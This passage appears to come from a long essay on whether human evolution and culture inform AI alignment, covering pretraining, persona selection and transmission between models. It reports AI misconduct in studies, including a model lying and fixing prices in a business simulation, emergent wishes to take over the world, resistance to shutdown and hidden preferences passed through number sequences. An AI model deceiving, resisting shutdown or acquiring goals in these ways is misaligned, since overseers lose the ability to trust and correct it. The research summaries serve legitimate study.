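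He adds that natural selection kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. If so, the contrast supports the cultural objection, because selection usually worked in species without much culture. But few animals live in conditions that would expose a mismatch between their drives and genetic fitness. Sea turtles have drives that are also proxies for fitness, and they don't learn them from culture. Newly hatched turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be over the sea, and street lights now lead some of them inland to die.

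Kulveit thinks we cannot rule out a sudden jump among AI systems, because we don't know whether human culture began with one. He imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by half. People might have been able to repeat such a string for ages before anyone stumbled on it, and the change would then have been sudden. If he is right, culture makes humans a worse model of how a training run produces goals, but it gives us another reason to worry about sudden change.

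### Did evolution succeed?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, rejects the idea that humans are an example of alignment failure. There are about eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and by his measure humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species, and we don't. He admits that we could not be here to look if our own species had failed in this way.

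TekhneMakre, Cannell's opponent in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, replied in the comments on Cannell's essay that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring but makes every member of the species slightly less fertile spreads until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, however much it would have helped everyone.

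Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, which limits genes of this kind. This group selection is usually weak, because migration keeps neighbouring groups genetically similar. TekhneMakre therefore describes what natural selection favours more accurately, so a large human population does not show that people pursue inclusive fitness.

In the dialogue, TekhneMakre points out that few men are keen to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to have more descendants. Cannell replies that some people go to great lengths to do so, and that any workable brain has to rely on proxies for fitness. TekhneMakre then gives up the claim that humans are "misaligned with evolution's utility function", because natural selection doesn't plan or prefer one distant future to another. TekhneMakre still claims that natural selection strongly favoured one thing and produced planners who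 pursue another, and calls this "selection-misalignment".

Neither side of the dialogue separates the effects of culture from those of genes. Humans became so numerous largely because of farming, medicine and other learned practices, so Cannell's example of success depends on culture as much as the monk's vow does. If a second optimizer makes human goals poor evidence that a single process fails, it also weakens the case for success based on population size. Cannell cites the old command to "be fruitful and multiply" as a sign of a deep drive to reproduce, but the command is also a cultural variant that helps a religion grow.

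Cannell's optimism about AI depends on there being many systems. He argues that a population can be well aligned even if hardly any of its members are, because their errors average out. This requires the errors to be largely independent. But teachers and neighbours can give a whole community the same small-family norm, which shifts everyone's behaviour in one direction, and copies of one AI model would presumably share their faults too. When a commenter on the dialogue asked about a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a random person cares about maximizing descendants, Cannell said he would not expect success.

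### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI alignment, objects to the first step of the analogy, which treats fitness as the target of evolution. Natural selection can favour opposite traits in different environments. For example, bacteria do better in one environment if they make a toxin and its antidote, and in another if they make neither. Sotala concludes that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection acts on a trait, and that treating it as the target is a mistake. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) gives this some support, arguing that fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection under each of the four definitions it examines, including inclusive fitness.

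A commenter replied with an example about moths. If a breeder chose a wing colour by drawing lots and bred for it, the target would be the colour. In the wild, dark moths become more common where darkness helps them survive, and pale moths where paleness does. The favoured colour changes but its connection with survival and reproduction stays the same, so it seems fair to say that selection is for survival and reproduction. On this view, fitness can be both a measurement and the most general description of what selection favours.

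Sotala accepts a modest version of the analogy, in which a drive that once had useful effects keeps operating when circumstances change, even if its effects are now different. He rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows behaviour departing catastrophically from its original goals. Modern readers can still understand what Homer's characters want. Someone from the distant past might find office life contemptible, but Sotala thinks that person could learn to get respect and affection there in new ways.

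If this is right, a monk's vow may be less of a departure than it looks. The monastery gives him a new way to satisfy old desires for respect and company, and his culture mostly teaches him a strategy. But the commenter's reply also applies here. Broad drives such as curiosity and fear of death can lead to actions nobody has taken before, such as eradicating smallpox. An AI could likewise keep familiar drives that we understand and still do something disastrous when it gains new options.

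Sotala also sees some hope in developers' ability to train an AI for one explicit goal from the start, which natural selection could not do with early humans. Another commenter replied that training for a goal always rewards every other goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. The agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors is an example. The debate about culture doesn't affect this argument, because it doesn't use humans as evidence.

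### Wants that need no ideology

Defenders of the analogy can avoid much of the cultural objection by choosing different examples, such as a taste for sugar, which owes little to religion or philosophy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that culture alone would produce a want of this kind with probability 0.1. The same calculation then raises the probability from 50 to about 71 per cent, close to the 75 per cent it would reach if culture played no part. Adding more evolved tastes would not raise it further, because they all come from the same evolutionary history.

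Culture still helps explain why the taste for sugar now causes harm, since people had to invent ice cream. But culture changed people's surroundings, while the taste itself stayed much the same. Contraception is a mixed case because it separates the evolved desire for sex from having children, but how many children a couple then choose to have depends partly on what their neighbours do.

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replies that natural selection could not have penalized a desire for ice cream when there was no ice cream. Developers can penalize an AI for behaviour they dislike, which is an advantage, but only for behaviour they have thought of or seen. They have the same limitation as natural selection when a behaviour becomes possible only after training, because they cannot penalize it during training.

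These examples support the claim that a single optimizer can produce goals that depart from what it selects for, and to some extent the claim that it tends to. They are less useful for predicting how bad the result will be, since a person can eat too much sugar and still raise a family. The human goals most like those of an AI devoted to some strange purpose are the ones for which people give up having children or sacrifice their lives, and those usually owe much more to culture.

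### Minds that culture could capture

Another answer is that culture could redirect human goals only because natural selection had built minds that allowed it. If people had cared about inclusive fitness above everything else, and had been able to judge what served it, preachers of celibacy would have found few recruits. That they found recruits easily reflects a fault in the minds natural selection produced.

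This challenges the second step of the objection, that culture would have produced the same goals in either case. Suppose culture alone produces non-fitness goals with probability 0.8 if a single process tends to misfire, but only 0.2 if it doesn't, because well-made minds resist such goals. The overall probability of non-fitness goals is then 0.98 in the first case and $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$ in the second. Our estimate that a single process tends to misfire rises to about 69 per cent, which restores most of the lost evidence.

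It is uncertain how far minds can be good at learning and still resist harmful ideals. If Boyd and Richerson are right that a filter for harmful customs would take too many resources, openness to harmful ideals is a side effect of a valuable ability to learn, so a process that works well can still produce it. That would put the second probability above 0.2 and weaken the answer.

Genetic resistance to a rare celibate order would spread very slowly, so some of what looks like a failure of evolution may be slow correction. AI developers can retrain a model much faster. But they face a similar trade-off, because they want a system to keep learning from people and documents after training, which it must do to be useful, yet it would soon take on someone else's goals if it accepted everything it heard.

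On this view, the human case gives less support to the idea that training mysteriously produces a strange goal, and more to the idea that training can leave an agent's goals open to later influences. Developers who took this seriously would test how a system behaves at the end of training and whether it keeps its goals after long exposure to people's arguments.

### If AI development is not a single process

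The objection also depends on AI training being a single process. Developers train a model in several stages with different objectives, and which of these resembles culture is a separate question. They also choose which models to keep and which methods to reuse. Cannell compares genetic evolution to this wider process, in which researchers combine ideas from earlier papers and experiments to produce new designs. TekhneMakre describes the process less favorably, with researchers keeping whatever does something impressive and patching whatever goes noticeably wrong, which may not produce a system that shares their goals.

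If several processes with different criteria shape an AI, a species shaped by both genes and culture may be a better comparison than one shaped by genes alone. Culture is then no longer a reason to dismiss the human case. But the lesson differs from the one Soares draws. The human case would show that when two processes shape the same mind, its goals may match neither criterion, and that improving the first process might not help if the second keeps moving those goals in another direction. The second process isn't always harmful, since for most of history culture helped people raise more surviving children.

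Pope says that to repeat what happened with human culture, a developer would have to create an inner learning process whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He thinks nobody sensible would do this. The first and last conditions seem easier to meet by accident than he suggests, for example if AI systems learned from one another's work while their developers checked only the results. The billionfold difference is less likely, but a second process can change goals with a much smaller one, as when the small-family norm spread within a few generations.

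Supervision may be the most important difference. Developers can examine an AI system and correct it, provided that they understand what they see and the system doesn't resist, whereas natural selection had no way to revise a monastery's teachings when its members had no children. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to their assumptions about supervision. Optimists tend to picture AI under close supervision, while pessimists picture it acting with much more autonomy. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic.

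The best evidence on these questions should come from AI systems themselves. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the analogy between evolution and AI training to estimating one war's casualties from the average of all wars. That is reasonable before the war begins, but almost any direct report from the front is better. Soares said in 2022 that he would not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects the failure only when systems become far more capable. He may be right about that test, but anyone who sets aside results from current systems must rely more on the human case, which culture makes harder to interpret.

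## Does pretraining on human text give a model a cultural layer?

Developers first pretrain a language model, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a large body of mostly human text well, one word or fragment of a word at a time. In post-training, they then train it to be helpful, using chosen examples, ratings or task rewards. If either stage resembles growing up in a culture, it seems to be pretraining, since people such as monks, revolutionaries and advice columnists wrote the text and put their ideals into it. It is much harder to say whether the model ends up with any of those ideals as its own goals.

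### What the text carries

Pretraining text is far from a representative sample of what people have thought. It includes an idea only if someone wrote it down and other people then copied, printed, quoted or at least kept it. A monastic rule may survive in hundreds of copies and commentaries, while nobody recorded what a nearby farmer thought of it. Much of the cultural selection therefore happened before any developer collected the text. This selection also affects how well a model learns each idea. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that these models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare.

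Pretraining text contains norms and ideals, arguments for them, ideologies, and stock characters such as the wise abbot or the machine that turns on its makers. Characters matter because predicting a story requires tracking what the people in it want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a model that had only been pretrained. In a story the model helped write, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David sends a lukewarm reference. A model could hardly continue such a story well without some representation of ambition.

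Much of what a novice learns is also missing from the text because nobody writes it down, such as how annoyed the abbot really is when someone comes late to prayers. And people write for readers whose approval they want. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that public documents typically condemn unethical acts, so a model that continues the phrase "Killing innocent people is" will almost always produce something like "morally wrong". Editorials probably do condemn such acts, but pretraining text also includes plenty of fiction with villains.

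### Describing, acting out and holding

Being able to describe an ideal such as lifelong poverty, being able to act it out, and holding it are easily confused when discussing a model. A model that can describe the ideal can explain what a vow of poverty requires and why people take it. A model that can act it out can write as a friar would when asked to. A model that holds the ideal would favour poverty in many different situations without being asked to play a friar, and would keep doing so when someone argued against it or when poverty got in the way of another goal.

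Current models can clearly describe ideals, but how well they act them out is a matter of degree. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) found this in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. They told it to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, then scored how closely its answers matched those of real people. When GPT-4o replied with only the number of an option, it scored 0.66 for the United States and Japan, 0.60 for China and 0.58 for India. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the scores rose to between 0.63 and 0.71. When it wrote editorials or social media posts instead, between 29 and 40 per cent of the results did not clearly favour either option.

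These scores measure how well GPT-4o role-played, not whose values it held. Even as a measure of role-play, the ranking is uncertain, because the margins of error for the United States and China overlap. To find out whose values a model favours by default, researchers would have to question it without naming a country, and in several formats, since the format alone changed the scores here.

A model may use some of the same mechanisms to act out a value as to hold it. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the internal mechanisms a model uses when it expresses values unprompted with those it uses when instructed to express them. The two share core components, but each also has some of its own. The paper suggests that models mostly form the underlying concepts in pretraining and that post-training then steers them, though this is an interpretation based partly on other research.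 If that is right, a model needs much the same concepts to play a friar who values poverty as it would to hold that value, so we can learn little from a good performance about whether the model holds it.

### Is a model more like a library or a character?

On one view, nothing in a model could hold an ideal. Farrell and colleagues describe large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out nearly all the detail, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, people create new values, and these technologies transmit and reorganise them.

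Shalizi (2025), one of the four researchers behind this view, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. By this definition, language models and sound recording are both cultural technologies. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell for the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats the group's claim that it is a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

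This view explains why a model can describe many contradictory creeds, since a library can contain them all. It is less helpful once developers give a model a task and let it act. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Farrell and his co-authors could reply that the goal came from the people who set the task, but nobody had told the model to lie, and a library would not have lied.

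Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose a different view, the persona selection model. In it, pretraining produces something like an author who can write a huge range of characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Each training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is, so rewarding a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would have given it.

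The best support for this comes from training that has unexpected side effects. In experiments that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to put security flaws into code that users had asked for, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the models may have been learning to play that sort of character. This would explain why the same training didn't have this effect when users asked for insecure code. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of bad behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

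In one of the odder pieces of evidence, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the first words of a private thought about its secret goal, and it completed the thought with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded this. A runaway AI makes paperclips in a famous thought experiment, so the model apparently supplied an AI villain's usual goal. But the opening words strongly suggested a villain, so this is evidence of acting out a goal rather than holding it.

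A test with an imaginary coin toss gives stronger evidence that a model holds a preference. Researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on the toss, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message instead of replying to it. One task was a dice problem, a kind of work the model tends to prefer, and the other was to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. It was writing as the user, so the preference seems to extend beyond the Assistant character that post-training had taught it to play.

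The researchers ran 50 versions of this test. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each side of the coin a probability of about 50 per cent. That is the correct prediction for a fair coin, so the result shows only that whatever the model had learned about right and wrong was not yet affecting its predictions about coins, not that pretraining had left it indifferent to mass poisoning.

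Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The Assistant may be the only thing in the system with goals, like a person inside a simulation, or the underlying network may have its own goals and play the Assistant only when that serves them. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour does not have to come from characters in text. Much longer post-training would give such behaviour more opportunity to develop in other ways. The evidence may also be skewed, because structures left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones formed in post-training.

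### What happens when the pretraining text changes?

If models pick up characters from text, changing how the text portrays AI should change how a model behaves when it plays an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds as sinister, about 9 per cent of the total. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent machine-written documents, including news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

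The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the misaligned action was to make a successor model secretly loyal to the assistant's values. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 scenarios but not in the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

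| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text is the most informative test of culture's effect, because it is the only comparison that isolates what people had written for their own reasons. When their discussion of AI was removed, misaligned choices fell by 14 and 18 percentage points. The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is larger, but it came from documents that the researchers had other models write for the purpose. There were about 2,800 for each scenario, so a good result on those scenarios is not surprising. The 6 per cent on the other scenarios is more impressive, although one model had written both sets of questions in the same format.

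A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the higher figures, 45 and 51 per cent, may reflect no strong tendency either way rather than a preference for it.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which did not erase the effect of pretraining. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one whose pretraining included stories of good behaviour.

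But after post-training, the model pretrained on stories of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Perhaps post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that descriptions of malign AI in pretraining lead to a more malign assistant, but this happened in only some versions of the experiment. In some models that were given the stories only late in pretraining, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training.

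Good stories also worked when they came late. A model trained on them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training. The rate was 13.2 per cent for a model trained on them throughout, even though it had about ten times as many good stories.

The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from carrying out a long task. Leading companies also use more extensive post-training than the researchers did.

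### How much does post-training decide?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tracked their values during post-training. At many points in this training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

The models' stances changed early, in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a machine-written set of practical instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral, and the probability of a supportive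 answer rose by 0.15. The neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the older model that generated the chatbot's side of the conversations.

Training on pairs of better and worse answers usually changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the two answers in a pair tend to express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about which values to prefer. Some changes were still fairly large. For example, one training method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

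*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracks a different trait, the tendency to give way when a user disagrees, across 29 model lineages. This tendency rose in some lineages and fell in others, usually by a moderate amount, but the questions on which a model gave way changed almost completely. On a scale of similarity to the released model's pattern, where the released model itself scores 1, the median model before post-training scored 0.03.

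These findings show when a model's stance forms but not what earlier learning it draws on, so they don't rule out a large role for pretraining. A model can probably become neutral on immigration so quickly because it has already learned from a great deal of writing about immigration, some of it neutral. Similarly, a recruit may pick up an order's habits within a month, but only because he already speaks the language.

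In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They then post-trained three pretrained models on mixtures that ranged from all one group's answers to all the other's. On the questions covered in training, the models were generally more one-sided than the mixtures, so if 70 per cent of the examples came from one group, a model would typically side with that group more than 70 per cent of the time. The models leaned the same way on questions that training had not covered, but less strongly.

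This looks like conformist copying in people, although the models were not trying to find out what the majority thought. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Some of these preferences were hard to shift. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of changing a model's answers after training. One method changed 58 per cent of answers in models that had shown no clear preference after either the first or the last stage of training, but only 2 per cent in models that had favoured Republican answers after both. Resistance to pressure is one sign of holding a value, so post-training can apparently produce fairly firm preferences. But a model that is close to undecided is naturally easier to move, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how resistant the others were.

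### How a model's upbringing differs from a monk's

A model learns from text differently from how a person learns a culture, and this affects what we should expect the model to learn.

| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the stages | Evolved drives, then culture | Human text, then training for a role |
| Who chooses the material | Parents, neighbours and institutions, and later the learner | Developers, from what people have written and kept |
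| Teachers | Relatively few, met over one lifetime | A vast number of authors from many centuries, all at once |
| What happens to a creed | The learner usually adopts one and lives by it | The model learns to predict many, including rival ones |

It matters whether drives come before culture. A young man who meets an admired abbot already wants respect and company, and the monastery offers him both. A network begins pretraining with random weights and no drives, so a creed cannot take hold during pretraining by satisfying drives that already exist. The closest thing to a drive comes later, when post-training rewards some behaviours over others.

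People also choose more of their influences as they get older. A teenager with doubts can look for others who share them, whereas a model doesn't choose its pretraining text. Developers can leave whole subjects out of that text, as Tice and colleagues did, but parents can rarely keep a subject from their children for long.

A boy brought up near a monastery may hear very little against it, while a model pretrained on human text learns from the abbot's sermon, the pamphlet that calls monks parasites and the novel about a monk who runs away. To predict all three, the model has to represent each point of view, but it does not have to agree with any of them. Many creeds forbid their followers to take rival creeds seriously, and a model can learn to predict that prohibition without adopting it.

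Pretraining exposes a model to a huge range of conflicting views without requiring it to adopt any one of them. Post-training resembles the monastery more closely in this respect, because it uses a much narrower set of approved examples to produce one kind of character.

### Why copying culture is not a second process of selection

Pretraining copies the products of cultural selection, much as photographing every flower in a meadow records what natural selection produced without helping any flower leave more seeds. Pretraining favours network settings that predict the text better, and the ideals in the text do not compete with one another to survive.

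Suppose a tenth of the sermons in the training text recommend celibacy. A perfect predictor would recommend it in about a tenth of the sermons it wrote. Every copy of a sermon counts equally in training, so celibacy's share would not grow, and the selection term in the Price equation would be zero. Real models predict imperfectly and may distort the shares, but such errors are closer to a learner's mistakes than to selection.

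Developers do select by their own criteria when they filter text or add more of it. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found also changes how common an opinion is. But either process would have to repeat over many rounds to resemble cultural evolution, for example if models learned from one another's output.

Pretraining is a single training process on text that cultural selection had already shaped, by criteria no developer chose, whereas long-running selection on both genes and culture may have shaped human goals. A monastery's teachings, for example, could keep changing over the centuries in ways that attracted more recruits. A model learns from whatever versions people had written down when developers collected the text, and learning to predict those teachings does not make them better at attracting followers.

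### Human norms and scripts for rebellion

A stock of ready-made characters could help developers, who don't have to build honesty from nothing if a model has already learned to write thousands of honest characters. Heylighen argues that models learn what people know and what they value from the same text, so we should not expect highly intelligent models to have bizarre goals. Marks and colleagues add that if a model picks up a dangerous motive from a character in human writing, the motive should be familiar, such as ambition or resentment. Researchers could then look for it by studying how the model represents that motive in human characters.

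The same stock of characters includes HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Marks and colleagues, assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips.

More sympathetic characters could also cause problems. Heroes in human stories usually fear death and resent captivity, and few would accept being switched off or working alongside many copies of themselves. An Assistant based on such characters might resist being shut down because a person would, even if post-training had never rewarded resistance. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add new role models to the training text. Anthropic has already trained models on stories of AI systems behaving well, and it treats Claude's constitution partly as a description of a new kind of character.

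Heylighen doubts that anything a model takes from text could amount to a drive. A living thing dies unless it keeps rebuilding itself, and he thinks all values ultimately come from this need, through evolved drives such as hunger and fear. A model has no body to maintain and does nothing to restore its power after an outage. He says it has "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". He also thinks it has no wish to dominate anyone, because such wishes evolved in animals that competed for resources. He worries more about flattery, since companies select models for pleasing their users.

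Heylighen's distinction is useful but less reassuring than he suggests, because the monk's vow of celibacy is an acquired preference too. The monk may keep it for sixty years although it does nothing for his survival. Heylighen could answer that the vow depends on evolved drives, such as the wish for respect, and that a model has nothing similar to sustain its preferences. That may make them weaker or easier to change. But a model does not need to want power to act out a character who does, and if it controls real tools, the damage could be just as great.

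Researchers can test whether an acquired preference can last without drives to sustain it. Results from the coin test and from models trained on survey answers suggest that some preferences are fairly robust after post-training, at least over short exchanges. A harder test would take models that differ only in their pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did, and give them long tasks in which keeping to an ideal means performing worse. If the models behaved differently from one another even when nobody had asked them to play a part, that would be much better evidence that they had taken an ideal from human culture and held it.

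## Are ideas selected as they pass between AI models?

Pretraining gives a model the results of past cultural selection without continuing the process. Selection could start again if texts, habits or instructions pass from model to model and some are copied more than others over many rounds. This might happen through at least four channels.

| Channel | What varies | What copies it | What would decide success |
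|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that exchange messages or share notes | Advice and strategies | Other agents reread and rewrite it | Which notes agents reuse |
| Model output in later training text | Phrases, opinions and characters | Training on published text | What people and websites publish and keep |
| Models trained on another model's answers | Habits and preferences | Training on those answers | Which models developers use as teachers |
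| Prompts and personas that users share | Instructions that bring out a character | Users paste them into new chats | Whether users want to pass the character on |

Experiments show plenty of copying through these channels, but they rarely show selection.

### Models that retell stories

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT to summarize a story, then to summarize its own summary, and then to summarize the result. They took their material from five earlier experiments with people and ran five of these chains for each. Like people, ChatGPT kept some kinds of content more than others. In a report on running shoes, it was much more likely to keep a warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles than a remark about the fabric's smell. The share kept was about 52 percentage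 points higher for threats than for the content they were compared with, 32 points higher for social information such as a student's affair with a professor, and 6 points higher for details that fit gender stereotypes.

Language models did not evolve to notice threats, as people may have. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that people preferentially kept and spread threatening stories, so the training text contains many of them and the model reproduces the pattern. Most of the change to the story came in the first summary, and it was fairly stable after that.

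Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested six models in much longer chains of 50 steps. They started from 20 human texts and told the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Toxicity soon fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of a small Llama model after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine, so testing only single replies would have been misleading about which model was less toxic over a long chain.

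To locate the attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

$$z_{50} = I + s z_0$$

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on $I/(1-s)$, and attraction is stronger the closer *s* is to zero. For example, if *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 0.5, and a text that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.58 after 50 steps and about 0.52 after 100. Attraction was strongest when models could continue a text freely and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet because it counts even a slight pull.

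Each text had exactly one successor, as in transmission chains with people, so there could be no selection. The models did not change either, because nobody retrained them.

### Agents that copy the successful

Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection in a 2024 experiment with a donor game, in which one agent can give up resources to benefit another. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents received the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies, according to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those built on Gemini 1.5.

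Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not have caused these changes. New agents might have made any advice more cooperative, no matter which agents had survived to give it. An experiment needs a control population without selection to separate selection from this effect, called guided variation, and the market study includes one. The study also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they cannot simply work out a winning strategy.

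Shared habits can also arise without anyone ranking the agents. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) studies populations of small networks that develop communication conventions without learning from any human language. But a convention can be useful to everyone without being anyone's goal, and in the donor game the researchers decided that high scorers would survive. Neither experiment shows what would spread among working agents that choose for themselves which notes to reuse.

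### Text that returns to the training data

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, rare expressions can disappear by chance. This is called drift, and it also happens in human culture, for example when the only weaver who knows a pattern dies. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, calculates that if a word makes up a share *p* of the text and the next batch contains *M* words, the chance that it is missing from the batch is $(1-p)^M$. In a batch of 120,000 words, a word that normally appears once in 100,000 words has a 30 per cent chance of vanishing. There is no selection against the word, and its expected frequency stays the same, but once it has gone, a model that learns only from that batch cannot bring it back.

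*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) tested a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. When the model was trained on its own output for 12 generations, drift alone predicted the loss of variety very closely. Fresh human text replaced what was lost, much as migrants can bring a forgotten custom back to a village. A small pretrained neural model lost more variety than drift predicted in the first generation and less afterwards, so drift may not fully describe the models people use.

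Selection happens when people or software choose what to publish. Riis shows that if publication reflects what is already typical, recycled text gradually loses any structure that a simple model cannot reproduce. If publishers reward correctness, quality or novelty, some of that structure survives. Riis proves this only for models that count sequences of words and does not claim that large language models follow the same equations. Still, the result suggests that what happens to an ideal in recycled text depends heavily on who filters the text and what they reward.

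At least one character may have spread between AI models. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural variant that lasts partly because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

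Sydney is a single case, though, and people noticed it because it spread. Nobody has counted the strange chatbot characters that failed to spread. People also did most of the copying, probably because Sydney was alarming, so human taste may explain its spread better than anything about machines.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a preference that the answers never mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains words and train the student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats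 as its favourite animal more often than before.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original network unchanged, but not when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A Qwen model originally named wolves in 9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named them in 50 per cent, but in only 13 per cent if the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. However, Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so the same limits may not apply there.

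Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether such a preference lasts. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and passed each one's preference down a line of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers the previous model had generated. When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers mentioned owls every time. The first students mentioned them in 56 per cent of answers and the tenth students in 21 per cent, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The researchers had picked two of the three lines because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter, so other lines might lose the preference sooner.

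A preference can weaken as it is copied and still spread if the models that have it teach more students than other models do. A rough calculation can treat the rate of owl answers as if it were the share of students that keep the preference. In the later generations, each step kept about 93 per cent of the preference, so owl-preferring models would need only about 8 per cent more students than other models for it to spread. The first step kept just 56 per cent, and at that rate they would need 80 per cent more. In the experiment, however, every model taught exactly one student, so the preference was inherited but not selected.

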